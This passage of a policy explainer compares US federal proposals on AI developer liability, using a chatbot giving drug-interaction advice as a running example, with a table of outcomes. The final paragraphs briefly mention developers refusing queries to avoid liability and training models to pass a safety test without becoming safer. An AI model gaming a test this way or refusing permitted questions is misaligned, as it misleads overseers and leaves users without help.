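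But the man could end up with no remedy. If the software had caught every earlier interaction, a jury might decide that the doctor reasonably trusted it. The developer would be immune even if it had carelessly broken that feature in an update.

The conditions also encourage disclosure more than care. A developer could disclose that its model often misses drug interactions, decline to make a cheap fix, and keep its immunity unless a court found this reckless. A developer must also update its documents within 30 days after it "discovers" a serious new kind of failure, which gives it a reason not to look for one. Congress could fix this by also requiring regular testing.

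As of April 2026, the American Institute of Physics' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025) listed no cosponsors for the bill and no action since its introduction. The bill's effective date of December 1, 2025 has passed.

### Overriding state law

Most lawsuits against AI companies rely on state laws, so Congress could also create a shield by preempting those laws. The White House framework recommends that states not penalize developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models, according to Steptoe's *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework*. Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* compares this to Section 230 but notes that the framework would limit state penalties for what people do with a model rather than liability for publishing.

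Such a rule might block Minnesota's fines on companies whose software lets people make fake nudes. Its effect on the Florida widow's lawsuit over the university shooting is less clear. States would keep "generally applicable laws," according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *The White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and negligence law is one, but her claim is also about a third party's crime. The law firm Alston & Bird also finds the recommendation's scope unclear. Crossan, Franco and Serafino explain in *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the framework is nonbinding.

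In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). More than 200 state legislators, split almost evenly between the parties, asked Congress to remove the preemption, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

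Obernolte and Trahan's narrower *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July, would bar states from imposing their own rules on AI developers about disclosure, outside audits or incident reports for catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists recent California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States would keep their general laws, including negligence law, and their rules protecting minors.

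The bill's liability shield protects auditors, not developers. The largest developers would have to hire licensed organizations to assess their precautions, and victims of a catastrophe could sue those organizations only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Discovery couldn't begin until the auditor had a chance to seek dismissal. This might persuade more organizations to do the work, but a careless auditor would risk little beyond losing its license. As of early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action since the bill went to two House committees on July 23.

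Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a different bill. It would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The senators had not published any text by mid-September, so it isn't known whether the override would extend to ordinary lawsuits over AI.

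### One piece of medical advice under each proposal

| Proposal | The man asks the chatbot himself | His doctor asks it and passes on the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Current law | He can probably sue the developer for negligence. | He can sue the doctor, and probably the developer. |
| No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act | The same, but the developer couldn't raise Section 230. | The same, but the developer couldn't raise Section 230. |
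| AI LEAD Act | He also gets a federal claim against the developer. | He gets the same federal claim and can still sue the doctor for malpractice. |
| RISE Act | No change. | The developer is immune if it met the conditions and wasn't reckless. He can still sue the doctor. |
| White House framework | Probably no change, since no third party broke the law. | Unclear. The developer might call the doctor's malpractice a third party's unlawful conduct. |
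| FRONTIER Act | No change. | No change. |
| Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar draft | Unknown without a text. | Unknown without a text. |

None of the bills with a published text would give the developer of a consumer chatbot a defined way to show that it had been careful. Under the AI LEAD Act, a court could consider whether a product met applicable safety rules, but meeting them wouldn't defeat a claim against the developer. Congress could go further and presume that a developer was careful if its chatbot passed an independent test on dangerous drug combinations and the developer promptly fixed reported failures. A user harmed by the chatbot's advice could still win by showing that the company had hidden a problem or that the test had missed an obvious one.

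This would give developers a reason to test and less reason to refuse. Someone would have to keep the test up to date, though, and developers might train their models to pass it without making them safer on other questions.
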